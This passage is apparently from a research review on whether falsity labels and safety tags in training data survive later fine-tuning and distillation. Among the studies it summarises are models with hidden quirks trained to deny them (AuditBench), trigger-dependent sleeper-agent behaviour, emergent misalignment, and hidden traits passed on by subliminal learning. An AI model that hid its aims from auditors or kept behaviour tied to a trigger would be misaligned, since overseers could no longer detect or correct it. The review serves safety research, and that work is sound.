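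The result may also depend on how the model chose its words, because the full method includes a search procedure called SafeBeam. At each step, the model generates several possible continuations, and SafeBeam discards the half that the model rates most likely to be followed by the tag. If the 8% figure depends on this search, it shows that the model could still recognise unsafe text after the maths training, and so that the tag had kept its meaning, but not that the tag would have restrained the model without the search. A falsity label would normally have to work without one, since the user just asks a question and reads the answer.

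The models with the early tag also trained on some tagged examples during instruction tuning, shortly before the maths problems. Both models had therefore trained on the tag recently, and nobody knows how well the early tag's effect would have lasted without those later examples.

The team also didn't measure how quickly either tag faded. Before the maths training, all the models complied with close to 0% of requests, and at such low rates even large differences in log-odds barely change the compliance rate. In an invented example, a model with log-odds of −6 complies with about 0.2% of requests and one with −4 complies with about 1.8%, so both look safe. If the maths training adds 3 to each model's log-odds, the rates become 5% and 27%. The team found a similar pattern, but in this example both models' safety wears off equally fast.

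Finally, compliance is different from belief. Training only on maths answers might make a model less likely to refuse any request, whatever it still associates with the tag. The experiment also didn't measure how much of the harmful content the models retained, so it can't show how fast that content faded. It does give some reason to expect that a tag spread across a lot of pretraining text can keep its meaning through a short round of unrelated training.

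### Asking for the behaviour instead of warning about it

An inoculation prompt is an instruction that asks for a behaviour the model should not learn. The developer adds it to training examples and leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an inoculation prompt, the model learned both habits. When every training example started with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, though often still in capitals.

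They used the same method against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaves in unrelated areas. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may praise dictators or give dangerous medical advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated this wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to write insecure code.

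Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training text less surprising, which leaves the model less reason to change in general. The training loss shows how this could work. Let $z_y$ be the score that the model gives the correct next token $y$ before it converts its scores into probabilities. One training example pushes that score up in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_\theta(y \mid \text{context}).$$

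In an invented example, a model might give a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 after an English question but 0.9 after an instruction to speak Spanish. Training's push toward that word is 0.99 in the first case but only 0.1 in the second, because there the model already does most of what the example would teach it.

The instruction has to describe the behaviour to have this effect. A neutral instruction of similar length and wording, which mentioned code but not errors, did not prevent emergent misalignment. An instruction can also get its meaning from an earlier stage of training. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation prompt against Spanish. The equivalent prompt for Alice, an assistant who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

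A falsity label gives the model a reason to reject a claim but, unlike an inoculation prompt, isn't an instruction to make the claim. The false temperature below the label may therefore be nearly as surprising to the model as it would be without one. This could explain why, in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, disclaimers left belief in plausible claims almost intact, while an instruction to pretend, in effect an inoculation prompt for a belief, prevented it in chats.

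Inoculation also seems not to help once a model already has the behaviour. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained models to express an "evil" character, then trained them on more such text with an inoculation prompt. The prompt protected models that had not yet acquired the character but had no effect on those that had, though other researchers have reported reductions in existing behaviours in other settings. If a model already believes a false claim, training it on the same documents again with a better label might likewise do little to correct the belief.

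### Did the model never learn it, or only learn when to show it?

An inoculated model might behave well because it learned less of the unwanted behaviour. Or it might have learned all of it, but also learned to show it only after prompts like those in training. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these cases, but only the second leaves hidden behaviour that later training could bring out.

Dubiński and colleagues found evidence for such a rule by putting cues from the training data back into the test prompts. One of their datasets consists of insecure code that users request for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. This framing resembles a label because it explains why the bad code is there. GPT-4.1 models trained on these data gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, such as how to make money quickly. When the questions included a note about preparing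 class materials, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone did not cause the misbehaviour. The effect barely appeared in GPT-4o, where the rate with the note was 0.3%.

In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers about harmless personal details, such as a favourite composer, that together match Hitler's biography. Models trained without an inoculation prompt called themselves Hitler in 31% of replies when asked their name. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt at test time, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in many replies,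 so the models evidently responded more to the prompt's wording than to its meaning.

This raises the objection that inoculation results in general may partly reflect a change of prompt. An inoculated model is trained with one prompt and tested with another, while the comparison model usually has the same prompt for both. If fine-tuned behaviour tends to stay with the prompt it was learned under, any fixed sentence could make a model look safer, regardless of its meaning. Informal replications of seven published set-ups partly support this. In several of them, irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, also suppressed unwanted behaviour, and inoculation prompts often suppressed desirable behaviour too. Using thousands of rephrasings instead of one fixed prompt usually brought back some of the unwanted and desirable behaviour.

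But the objection doesn't explain everything. When Grant and colleagues replaced their "evil" prompts with random sentences or prompts about other traits, the models became about as evil as they did without protection. The "evil" prompts also lowered the training loss on evil text, as expected if they made that text less surprising. Each training example had one of five prompts chosen at random, which gave the model a less consistent cue than a single fixed sentence would. Grant and colleagues list the number of prompts and the length of training among the factors that affect the result, so both sets of findings may be right for their own set-ups.

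Another informal experiment tested more directly what an inoculated model had learned. It used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a dataset of bad medical advice. The model's answers to new medical questions were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched that advice.

| Prompt during training | Score without the prompt | Score with the prompt restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | – |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | 0.05 | 0.79 |
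| Neutral facts | 0.47 | 0.77 |

The scores with the prompts restored suggest that these models had learned the bad advice about as well as the model trained without a prompt. The middle row is ambiguous, because an instruction to be evil can make even an untrained model give bad answers. A fact about mosquitoes in Iceland doesn't do this, so the last row is better evidence of learned but hidden content. The model trained with neutral facts also misbehaved in 17–25% of its answers to general questions when they came after factual sentences it had never seen, while the untrained model never did. So a label with no relevant meaning may leave a behaviour that many ordinary prompts can bring back.

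Training on a model's own outputs or on written reasoning weakened this dependence on prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. With the prompt restored, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar test, 18.4% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were misaligned after ordinary training, and 3.1% after training on answers that included the reasoning behind them. The reasoning in each example may have shown the model that the wrong answers were deliberate.

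### Does the behaviour spread after further training?

If a model links content to a label, later training could weaken that link so that the content starts to appear in ordinary answers, which would be a sleeper effect. Dubiński and colleagues came close to testing this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. They asked the standard questions either with no system prompt or with one that told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data.

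More chat examples made misaligned answers rarer both with and without this cue. After 10,000 examples, the rate was 0.1% or less without the cue and 0.41% with it. The 0.41% represents about ten of 2,400 answers, all to a few of the eight questions, so the exact rate is uncertain. The original GPT-4o had given no misaligned answers. The team found a similar pattern when it used the Alpaca instruction data instead of the chats, and again with DeepSeek-V3.1.

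Two other pairs of rates for GPT-4o help in interpreting these. One pair comes from the original study of emergent misalignment, in which the model had no further training. The other comes from models trained on the insecure code and the benign chats together. The last column gives the difference between the two rates in each pair, in log-odds.

| Training data | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue | Difference |
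|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | 2.0 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chats, mixed | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | More than 4.4 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | 0.1% or less | 0.41% | At least 1.4 |

Mixing the data made the behaviour depend much more strongly on the cue. The model saw both coding prompts and chats throughout training, so it could reduce its loss by treating them differently. Benign training afterwards seems to have lowered both rates by about 6 each in log-odds. The comparison is rough because the first row uses somewhat different questions and cues, but it gives no sign that the link between the behaviour and its context faded faster than the behaviour itself.

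Misaligned answers to ordinary questions became rarer during the later training, whereas a simple sleeper effect would have made them more common. The few that remained were still more frequent in contexts close to the original one. Dubiński and colleagues describe earlier work with similar results. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that harmful behaviour tied to a trigger could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training and still depend on its trigger.

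This is evidence against a general tendency for such links to break, but it does not test falsity labels. The insecure code carried no label, and the models trained on the educational or inoculated versions received no further training. The benign chats also demonstrated good behaviour, so unlike neutral text, they directly opposed the misaligned answers.

The two halves of the experiment would be easy to combine. A developer could train GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset, confirm that it answers standard questions well, and then continue training it on neutral text while testing it with and without the teaching note. If misalignment rose in the answers without the note, and did not rise comparably in a model trained on secure code, the framing's effect would have faded before the behaviour did. A second copy, trained on the same insecure code without the educational framing, would show how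 fast the behaviour fades by itself.

Such a test should include more than direct questions. In work at Anthropic, also described by Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model acted as an agent. False facts can persist similarly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false capital cities and then corrected the models with true statements. The models named the right capitals again, but decisions that relied on those facts did not recover.

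### Knowing when a fact was learned

A model may also keep information about where a claim came from without using it to answer. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) found that a model's activations contain a record of when it learned something. The experiment fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, in six stages. Each stage had questions and answers about a different set of famous people under random aliases, as in the reliability-tag experiment. The stages were otherwise alike, so nothing in the text showed their order.

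After training, the researchers asked the model what each alias meant and recorded its activations. The average activations for the six stages lay along a straight line in the order of training. A simple probe could distinguish first-stage aliases from last-stage aliases with more than 90% accuracy, even for aliases it had not been trained on.

They then trained the model for another 30 passes through all six sets mixed together, which did not reward keeping the stages apart. The probe's accuracy fell, mostly in the first few passes, but only to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining on one of the earlier sets moved its aliases to the "most recent" end of the line, and training longer on a set moved its aliases further in the same direction. The record therefore reflects both how recently and how much the model trained on something. Differences in activation size or in the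 model's confidence did not fully explain it.

After extra training on a version with two stages, the model could report this information, naming the right stage for about 80% of new aliases. Without the extra training, there was no evidence that it could do so. The researchers do not claim that a model uses the information in ordinary answers.

This resembles dissociation in humans, although a training stage doesn't indicate reliability. The random reliability tags are closer to a falsity label, and a probe could not read them from the model's activations while the model answered. A more detailed record, of the stage in which a particular question appeared, was also fragile. When every alias appeared in two stages with different questions, a probe identified a question's stage with only about 60% accuracy, and this signal disappeared completely after mixed training. A model may therefore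 keep a broad record of which subjects belonged together in training but lose the record of individual statements.

For the cake model, a developer could train a probe to separate claims that had carried a falsity label from equally false claims that had not. Both kinds would appear in the same training stage, so that the probe couldn't separate them by when the model saw them. Retraining the probe at each checkpoint would show whether the distinction was still there, even after the model had begun to answer 450°F.

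## What does distillation pass on, the content or the label?

A student model starts distillation without the teacher's false claim or the label marking it as false. Which of the two it learns, and how soon, depends on what the teacher writes. A developer might train the student on the teacher's answers about the claim, its answers about unrelated subjects, or its rewritten versions of the labelled documents.

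### Answers about the claim

Suppose a developer asks the cake teacher thousands of baking questions and trains a student on the replies. If the label still works, the teacher answers 350°F, and the student learns the right temperature without seeing the false figure or the warning. This student may be safer than its teacher, because its weights hold no false claim for later training to bring out. In support of this, Lee and colleagues (2025) distilled models trained to suppress a capability into fresh students and found that the hidden capability did not transfer.

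If the label has already faded, the teacher's replies recommend 450°F and the student gets unlabelled false text. The label can pass to the student only when the teacher mentions it, for instance by adding that some documents give a higher figure and are wrong. Replies to a question about oven temperature seldom include that much detail.

A label that half works is harder to deal with. If the teacher gives the false answer 12% of the time, about 12% of the student's examples on that question are false and carry no warning. Some developers also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of on the words it happened to produce. The loss at each position is then

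$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the teacher's probability for token $k$ and $q_k$ the student's. This is lowest when the two match, so the student can learn to give 450°F some probability even if every written answer said 350°F. Nobody reading the answers would notice.

### Answers about unrelated subjects

A student model can also pick up traits from text unrelated to those traits, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) named subliminal learning. They told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved owls, and had it write number sequences. They then removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a student on the rest. Gisler, He and Qiu report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that this student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Misaligned teachers passed on their misbehaviour the same way.

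Gisler and colleagues then tried ordinary sentences. A teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased statements such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", and strict filters removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students trained on these still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 19.1 points with sentences unrelated to animals, so the hostile wording did almost nothing to block the preference. But the wording also had little effect on its own, since hostile sentences paraphrased by the neutral teacher didn't make students choose dolphins any less often.

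Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain how a preference gets into a list of numbers. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, they define a preference gap, which in its simplest form is

$$G(p,r) = \log P(r \mid \text{owl prompt}, p) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt}, p).$$

Averaged over the responses that the owl-loving teacher actually writes, $G$ equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of responses. That is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the owl prompt changes what the teacher writes. So the teacher's number sequences are, on average, slightly more typical of an owl-lover. A student that starts as a copy of the same model can make them more probable by moving a little in the direction in which the owl prompt would push it. After many steps its total drift in that direction is

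$$\delta c = \sum_t \eta_t \gamma_t G_t + N,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $\gamma_t$ measures how readily the weights move that way, and $N$ collects everything else that training does.

For single examples, the gap barely predicted how far one training step moved the student (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). When the team sorted the data into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging within groups removes noise and would raise the correlation anyway, so an intervention gives better evidence. Ordinary training raised the owl preference of Qwen2.5-7B from 1.1% to 30.7% on average, though runs varied widely. A penalty on movement along the owl direction held the preference to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found that a single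 direction was involved when a preference for tigers passed through paraphrased text.

The account depends on teacher and student having similar internal directions. Liu and colleagues tested this by using each of three models as both teacher and student, and gave each student the sequences that should have affected it most. The figures show how often the student then named owls.

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
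|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Distillation can sometimes pass on a preference even when the teacher and student have different base models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used a Qwen teacher and a Llama student. The student's preference for one animal rose from about 1% to 34% after training on chat answers and maths solutions. The researchers suspect that this kind of preference is simple enough to pass between different models, and that the student may partly have learned to mention the animal's name.

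### How robust is the effect?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) raises the strongest doubts. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, whose size is set by the rank. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the team trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student trained under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Most experiments on open models, including those by Liu and colleagues, use LoRA, so distillation that updates every weight may not pass on traits like this at all.

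Training after distillation can also change the effect of an inherited trait. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) briefly trained small models on numbers generated by an owl-loving model, then on other data. Part of the effect was stored in the optimizer's momentum, a running average of recent gradients, and kept changing the weights after the owl data ended. Xu built three continuations from the same state, each only a few updates long and designed to produce a different result. On a log-likelihood scale, the earlier owl data lowered the preference for owls by 0.658 in one, raised it by 0.658 in another and left it almost unchanged in the third. The effect also varied across 42 ordinary continuations, where it was positive in 29 and negative in 13. A student that shows no sign of a trait may therefore still carry a trace of it.

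The preference gap suggests that the cake teacher would pass on little to its student. Believing in 450°F hardly changes how a model continues a list of numbers or answers a question about tax, and the gap is zero wherever the belief changes nothing. The same goes for a warning that concerns only cakes. Broad effects are more likely to transfer, such as a general readiness to accept made-up facts, or a general scepticism that the label produced. Prasanna and colleagues failed to transfer a hidden behaviour that depended on a trigger when the distillation data never included the trigger.

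### A quirk that arrives before its concealment

The first half of the same paper has the closest analogue to a content and a label that transfer at different speeds. Prasanna and colleagues tested whether distillation could expose a model that hides its aims. Their teachers were 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B from AuditBench, a published set of models with secret quirks. For example, one subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another flattered its users. Each had learned its quirk from synthetic documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4, much as the cake model learned about ovens, and was then trained to deny having the quirk.

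The teachers answered ordinary questions from the Alpaca collection, and the researchers trained students from the original Llama 3.3 70B on those answers for 2,000 steps. They then asked teachers and students 50 questions, such as what made them different from other assistants. The confession rate is how often a model described its quirk in response. The student figures below are each student's highest confession rate at any of 35 checkpoints, averaged over the quirks.

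| System prompt during the test | Teachers | Students at their peak |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only the name PRISM-4 | 4% | 16% |
| Mentions a secret goal and asks for openness | 7% | 40% |
| Asks for the goal and forbids denying it | 22% | 65% |

Taking the best of 35 results slightly inflates the students' rate. When the researchers simulated the same advantage for the teachers, the teachers' rate rose from 22% to 26%. The students also didn't get the quirks from visible examples, because removing every answer that displayed the quirk made no significant difference. One teacher grew more excitable as a conversation went on, which a single answer can't show, and its students still described this at a peak rate of over 80%.

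Most students confessed more and more as training continued. For a few quirks, though, the confession rate rose sharply and then fell. The researchers suggest that these students learned about the quirk first and learned to hide it later. A toy formula with invented numbers gives the same shape. If knowledge of the quirk builds up with a time constant of 200 steps and concealment with one of 1,000, then

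$$\text{confession rate} = \left(1 - e^{-t/200}\right) e^{-t/1{,}000},$$

which peaks at 58% after about 360 steps and is down to 14% by step 2,000.

The decline largely disappeared when the teachers had never been trained to conceal anything, which supports this reading. But in the paper's own experiments with animal preferences, where there was nothing to conceal, the preference also rose and then fell when the student went through a small dataset 8 or 16 times. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) also reports sudden spikes and reversals in animal preferences during training.

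A second set of AuditBench teachers, trained by a different method to deny their quirks, confessed in only 0.3% of answers to the most direct prompt. Their students reached only 7%, and some of those students' confession rates also rose and then fell. Prasanna and colleagues think these teachers may have lost much of their knowledge of their quirks, in which case the students' decline might reflect that loss and not a growing habit of hiding. The higher peaks in the table are firmer evidence than the shape of a few curves. They suggest that knowledge of a quirk passed to students more readily than the tendency to deny it, at least when teacher and student had the same base model. Students built on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B confessed in only 18% of answers to the most direct prompt.

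The case resembles a labelled claim in that one teacher has both a quirk and a tendency to conceal it, and both pass through the same data. But a model that conceals a quirk still acts on it while denying that it has it, whereas a falsity label that works stops the content from influencing the model. The teachers were also trained directly to deny their quirks, while a label usually reaches a model as a sentence in a document.

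The timing also differs. Here the label, which suppresses belief, arrives late, with more distillation from the same teacher, whereas in a sleeper effect it is present from the start and training on *other* data removes it. Belief in the false claim rises and then falls in both cases, so anyone who saw this pattern in a student would need to know which had happened, because a late label would mean the developer had stopped distillation too soon.

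The students also lost detail. Given three answers, an auditing model that didn't know the quirks named the right general topic in 78% of attempts with students and 38% with teachers. Given 50 answers, it described the quirk exactly in 49% of attempts with students and 62% with teachers. One teacher gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Its students often said they were positive towards AI safety researchers in general. They had learned the topic without the condition attached to it, and a claim might lose its falsity label in the same way.

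### Documents that the teacher rewrites

Developers often have a teacher model summarise or paraphrase documents to make more training text. Here the documents contain both the false claim and the label marking it as false, so what distillation passes on depends on which of these the teacher copies.

Models often drop the qualifications that scientists put on their findings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to find conclusions that had become broader, as when a result about the patients in one trial turned into a statement about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Asking for accuracy didn't help. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion,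 compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries after a plain request and 80 after a request to avoid inaccuracies. Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

Models can also drop words like "may" and "suggests" when they rewrite text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models made sentences sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain. When explicitly told to preserve certainty, the models raised and lowered it about equally often, but about 40% of the rewritten scientific sentences still differed in certainty from the original.

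A falsity label differs from a hedge, though, because "This document is false" changes the meaning of everything below it, and a model may be less likely to overlook it than a "may". Models sometimes add such labels themselves. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one central claim, which the models would accept in one version and reject in the other. All of the models were less faithful to the version they would reject, by 4 to 32 percentage points. Some inserted "falsely" or a disclaimer, while others reported the opposite of what the document said without signalling the change. One version of the open model Tulu 3 70B reversed claims without signalling it in 6% of summaries of unsafe or socially sensitive claims before preference training and 47% afterwards.

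A teacher that still believes 350°F is correct might therefore add a warning to the cake documents or correct the figure without saying so, and either would help the student. The models summarised faithfully at least 87% of the time on subjects where they had no firm belief, so a false claim about an obscure company would probably survive. The worst case is a teacher that has come to believe the false claim, because it might leave out the warning that conflicts with its beliefs. This is a guess, because Zahraei and colleagues varied the claims and not the warnings. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between what a model believed and how it changed a sentence's certainty.

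### What repeated rewriting does

Small losses add up when models rewrite text that other models have already rewritten. As a hypothetical case, let each rewrite keep the label 90% of the time and the claim 98% of the time. After five rewrites, $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the documents still have the label and $0.98^5 \approx 90\%$ still have the claim. If the two losses are independent, the share of documents that state the claim without a label after $n$ rewrites is

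$$0.98^n\,(1 - 0.9^n).$$

This share is about 10% after one rewrite and 37% after five, and it peaks at 59% after about seventeen. It then falls as the claims disappear too.

Real losses may not build up so steadily. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase radiology sentences repeatedly, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. With a constant loss of 20% per round, 67% would have sounded more certain after five. In the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first round. Claims also become less accurate with repeated rephrasing. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models rephrased news articles 100 times, and factual accuracy was still falling at the end.

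Rewriting material repeatedly can do damage that rewriting it once does not. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 keep notes on 19 puzzles it could already solve without notes. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, but only 53% by the tenth round when it revised them after each puzzle. One cause the team identified was that the notes kept a lesson but lost the conditions under which it applied.

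All of this loss happens in the text, not through forgetting in the weights. The rewriting model doesn't change, and a developer who kept the original documents can restore the missing labels. A student trained on the rewritten documents doesn't see the originals. After five rewrites in the hypothetical case, about 41% of the documents that still make the claim have no label. Slocum and colleagues put disclaimers on every document and still found little effect on plausible claims, so labels on only some of the copies would probably have even less effect.

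## Can a label be made to last?

A developer who wants to keep false or harmful text can maintain its label during later training, or change the text or the model so that less depends on the label. Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on falsity labels for particular claims, but several teams have tested related methods after further training.

| Method | What the developer does | Tests after later training |
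|---|---|---|
| Replay | Mixes some earlier data into the later training | Refusals, after chemistry text |
| Rewriting | Makes the judgement part of the text | Refusals, after harmless data |
| Repeated verdicts | Adds a safety judgement after every passage | Refusals, after harmless data |
| Paired corrections | Trains the model to answer false claims with the truth | None |
| Consistency training | Stops certain prompts from bringing the content back | None |
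| Source and quality tags | Marks where text comes from or how good it is | Only a final stretch of pretraining without tags |
| Removal | Leaves the content out | Attempts to train a missing ability back in |

### Replaying earlier data

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on chat models of 3 billion parameters that initially complied with about 2% of direct harmful requests. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the models complied with 20–60%, depending on how the team had pretrained them. When the team mixed 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training into the chemistry data, compliance stayed at about 2%.

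This test measured safety behaviour, not labels. The replayed examples showed the model how to handle harmful requests, so they directly taught the behaviour that the chemistry training had weakened. Replaying labelled documents could backfire, because each one repeats the false claim along with the warning.

The invented numbers used earlier for differential decay show how. Suppose replay adds $g$ per step to both the content's effect and the label's effect, which otherwise decay with time constants $\tau_m$ and $\tau_d$. Each effect settles where gain and loss balance, at $g\tau_m$ and $g\tau_d$, so the log-odds of belief settle at

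$$b = b_0 + g(\tau_m - \tau_d).$$

With $b_0 = -2$, $\tau_m = 10{,}000$ and $\tau_d = 2{,}000$, a gain of $g = 0.0003$ keeps the content at its original strength of 3 but holds the label at only 0.6. The model gives the false answer 60% of the time for as long as the replay continues. Without replay, this rate peaked at 40% and then fell.

Replaying ordinary questions about ovens with correct answers would be safer, because those answers never mention 450°F. But a developer would probably need such examples for every labelled claim, whereas 3,000 examples were enough to maintain a general habit of refusing. Replay also depends on whoever does the later training. Someone who downloads an open model may have neither the data nor any reason to use them.

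### Making the judgement part of the text

A model can learn a claim without learning the warning placed above it. Rewriting the claim makes this harder by putting the judgement into the sentence itself, for example by changing "bake at 450°F" to "450°F is too hot for most cakes, which need 350°F".

Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages in this way. They scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite those scoring 1 to 3 in a dozen formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures. They wanted every sentence to be safe even when read alone. For example, the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it is painful.

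The team turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into educational articles about ethics. In the earlier comparison of pretraining data, adding the rewritten pages to the safest ones cut compliance with harmful requests by about 10 points, to 33.6%. Adding the refusal dialogues and then the articles lowered it to 20.0%.

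The refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and the articles by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues say the articles produced the largest gain. The refusals also demonstrate the desired behaviour directly, so only the 10-point drop shows what rewriting adds.

Rewriting did worse in a more controlled test. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, pretrained small models on text about an invented world of drugs and their effects. They counted it as safe to state a drug's effects, even harmful ones, but unsafe to name a drug that would cause a given harm. After post-training, all the models refused direct requests for harm. The team then fine-tuned the models on harmless data and retested them.

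| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unsafe statements removed | 43.2% |
| Unsafe statements rewritten with a warning | 62.0% |
| Unsafe statements removed, safety verdicts added | 2.2% |

The rewritten statements may have done worse than removal because they still linked the drug to the harm. Removal also did badly, since a model that has learned what each drug does can infer which one causes a given harm. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought the rate close to zero, but also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

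Rewriting could work better for false claims than it did for the facts about the drugs. Those facts were true and stayed usable after rewriting, but a rewritten false claim can give the correct figure.

### A verdict after every passage

The verdicts in the last row of the table are short judgements, "safe" or "unsafe", that Li and colleagues inserted after every passage. They kept the format in post-training, so the model also writes verdicts while it answers. In the pretraining text, an end-of-text token follows each "unsafe" verdict, which teaches the model to stop there. The team also pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real web text, and in that model too, verdicts made harmful requests succeed less often after harmless fine-tuning.

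In people, the cues whose influence wore off were those that came after the message, but a label placed after the claim may work well for a language model. This order trains the model to go from a statement to a judgement of it, which it also has to do when a user brings up the claim. A warning at the top of a document trains it to go from the judgement to the statement.

However, harm often shows in the wording, so a model can learn to recognise it in text it has never seen. A wrong founding date for an obscure company reads just like a correct one, so the model has to remember how that particular claim was labelled, and training on other claims may not help.

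Minder and colleagues used longer judgements, in which a first-person voice comments on a passage in light of a written list of principles. They added these reflections to about a tenth of the pretraining documents, some harmful and some benign. The chemistry training weakened all the models' grasp of the principles. But models that had trained on reflections from the start still followed the principles better than models that trained on them only in the last stage of pretraining, and they also made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas. The early reflections gave no clear protection against harmful requests, so whether a judgement lasts may depend on the kind of test.

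Reflections written in the third person barely improved how well smaller models followed the principles. A falsity label is usually impersonal, so it may lack whatever made the first-person reflections effective.

Maini and colleagues found tags more durable when they were introduced in pretraining rather than in fine-tuning, but the very start of pretraining is not always the best time. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of rewriting, refusals and tags, introducing them at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%, with only safe text before that. When the models generated text in the ordinary way, starting at 20% was among the best choices both before and after maths training. Starting at the beginning worked best with SafeBeam, the search that steers away from the harm tag. A later start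 also meant less altered text overall, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of amount.

### Teaching the correction along with the claim

A developer can also train a model to respond to false claims with corrections. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) call this model immunization. They collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers, marked each as false and paired it with a correction. They added about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers, so the false claims were 5% of the examples, and then fine-tuned four open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on this mix.

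The models' average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. They rejected 76.0% of 200 false claims that were not in the training data, up from 45.8%. Models trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political ones, so part of what they learned carried over to other subjects.

In one model, raising the share from 5% to 20% increased rejections from 79.0% to 85.0% but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 57.9 to 55.2.

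These figures probably include effects other than those of the corrections. The team compared the trained models with untouched ones, not with models trained only on the ordinary questions. The rejection test also contained only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would have done well on it.

Raza and colleagues did not train the models further and retest them. They suggest "booster" training as future work, mainly to cover new false claims. Corrections have a likely advantage over bare labels, because a model that forgets that 450°F was marked as false may still retain the fact that cakes bake at 350°F. In Wahlheim and colleagues' pilot study, people remembered corrections best when they had seen both the false and the true detail. A developer could test whether this pairing helps a model by comparing bare labels with paired corrections on claims about invented companies.

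### Closing off the prompts that bring content back

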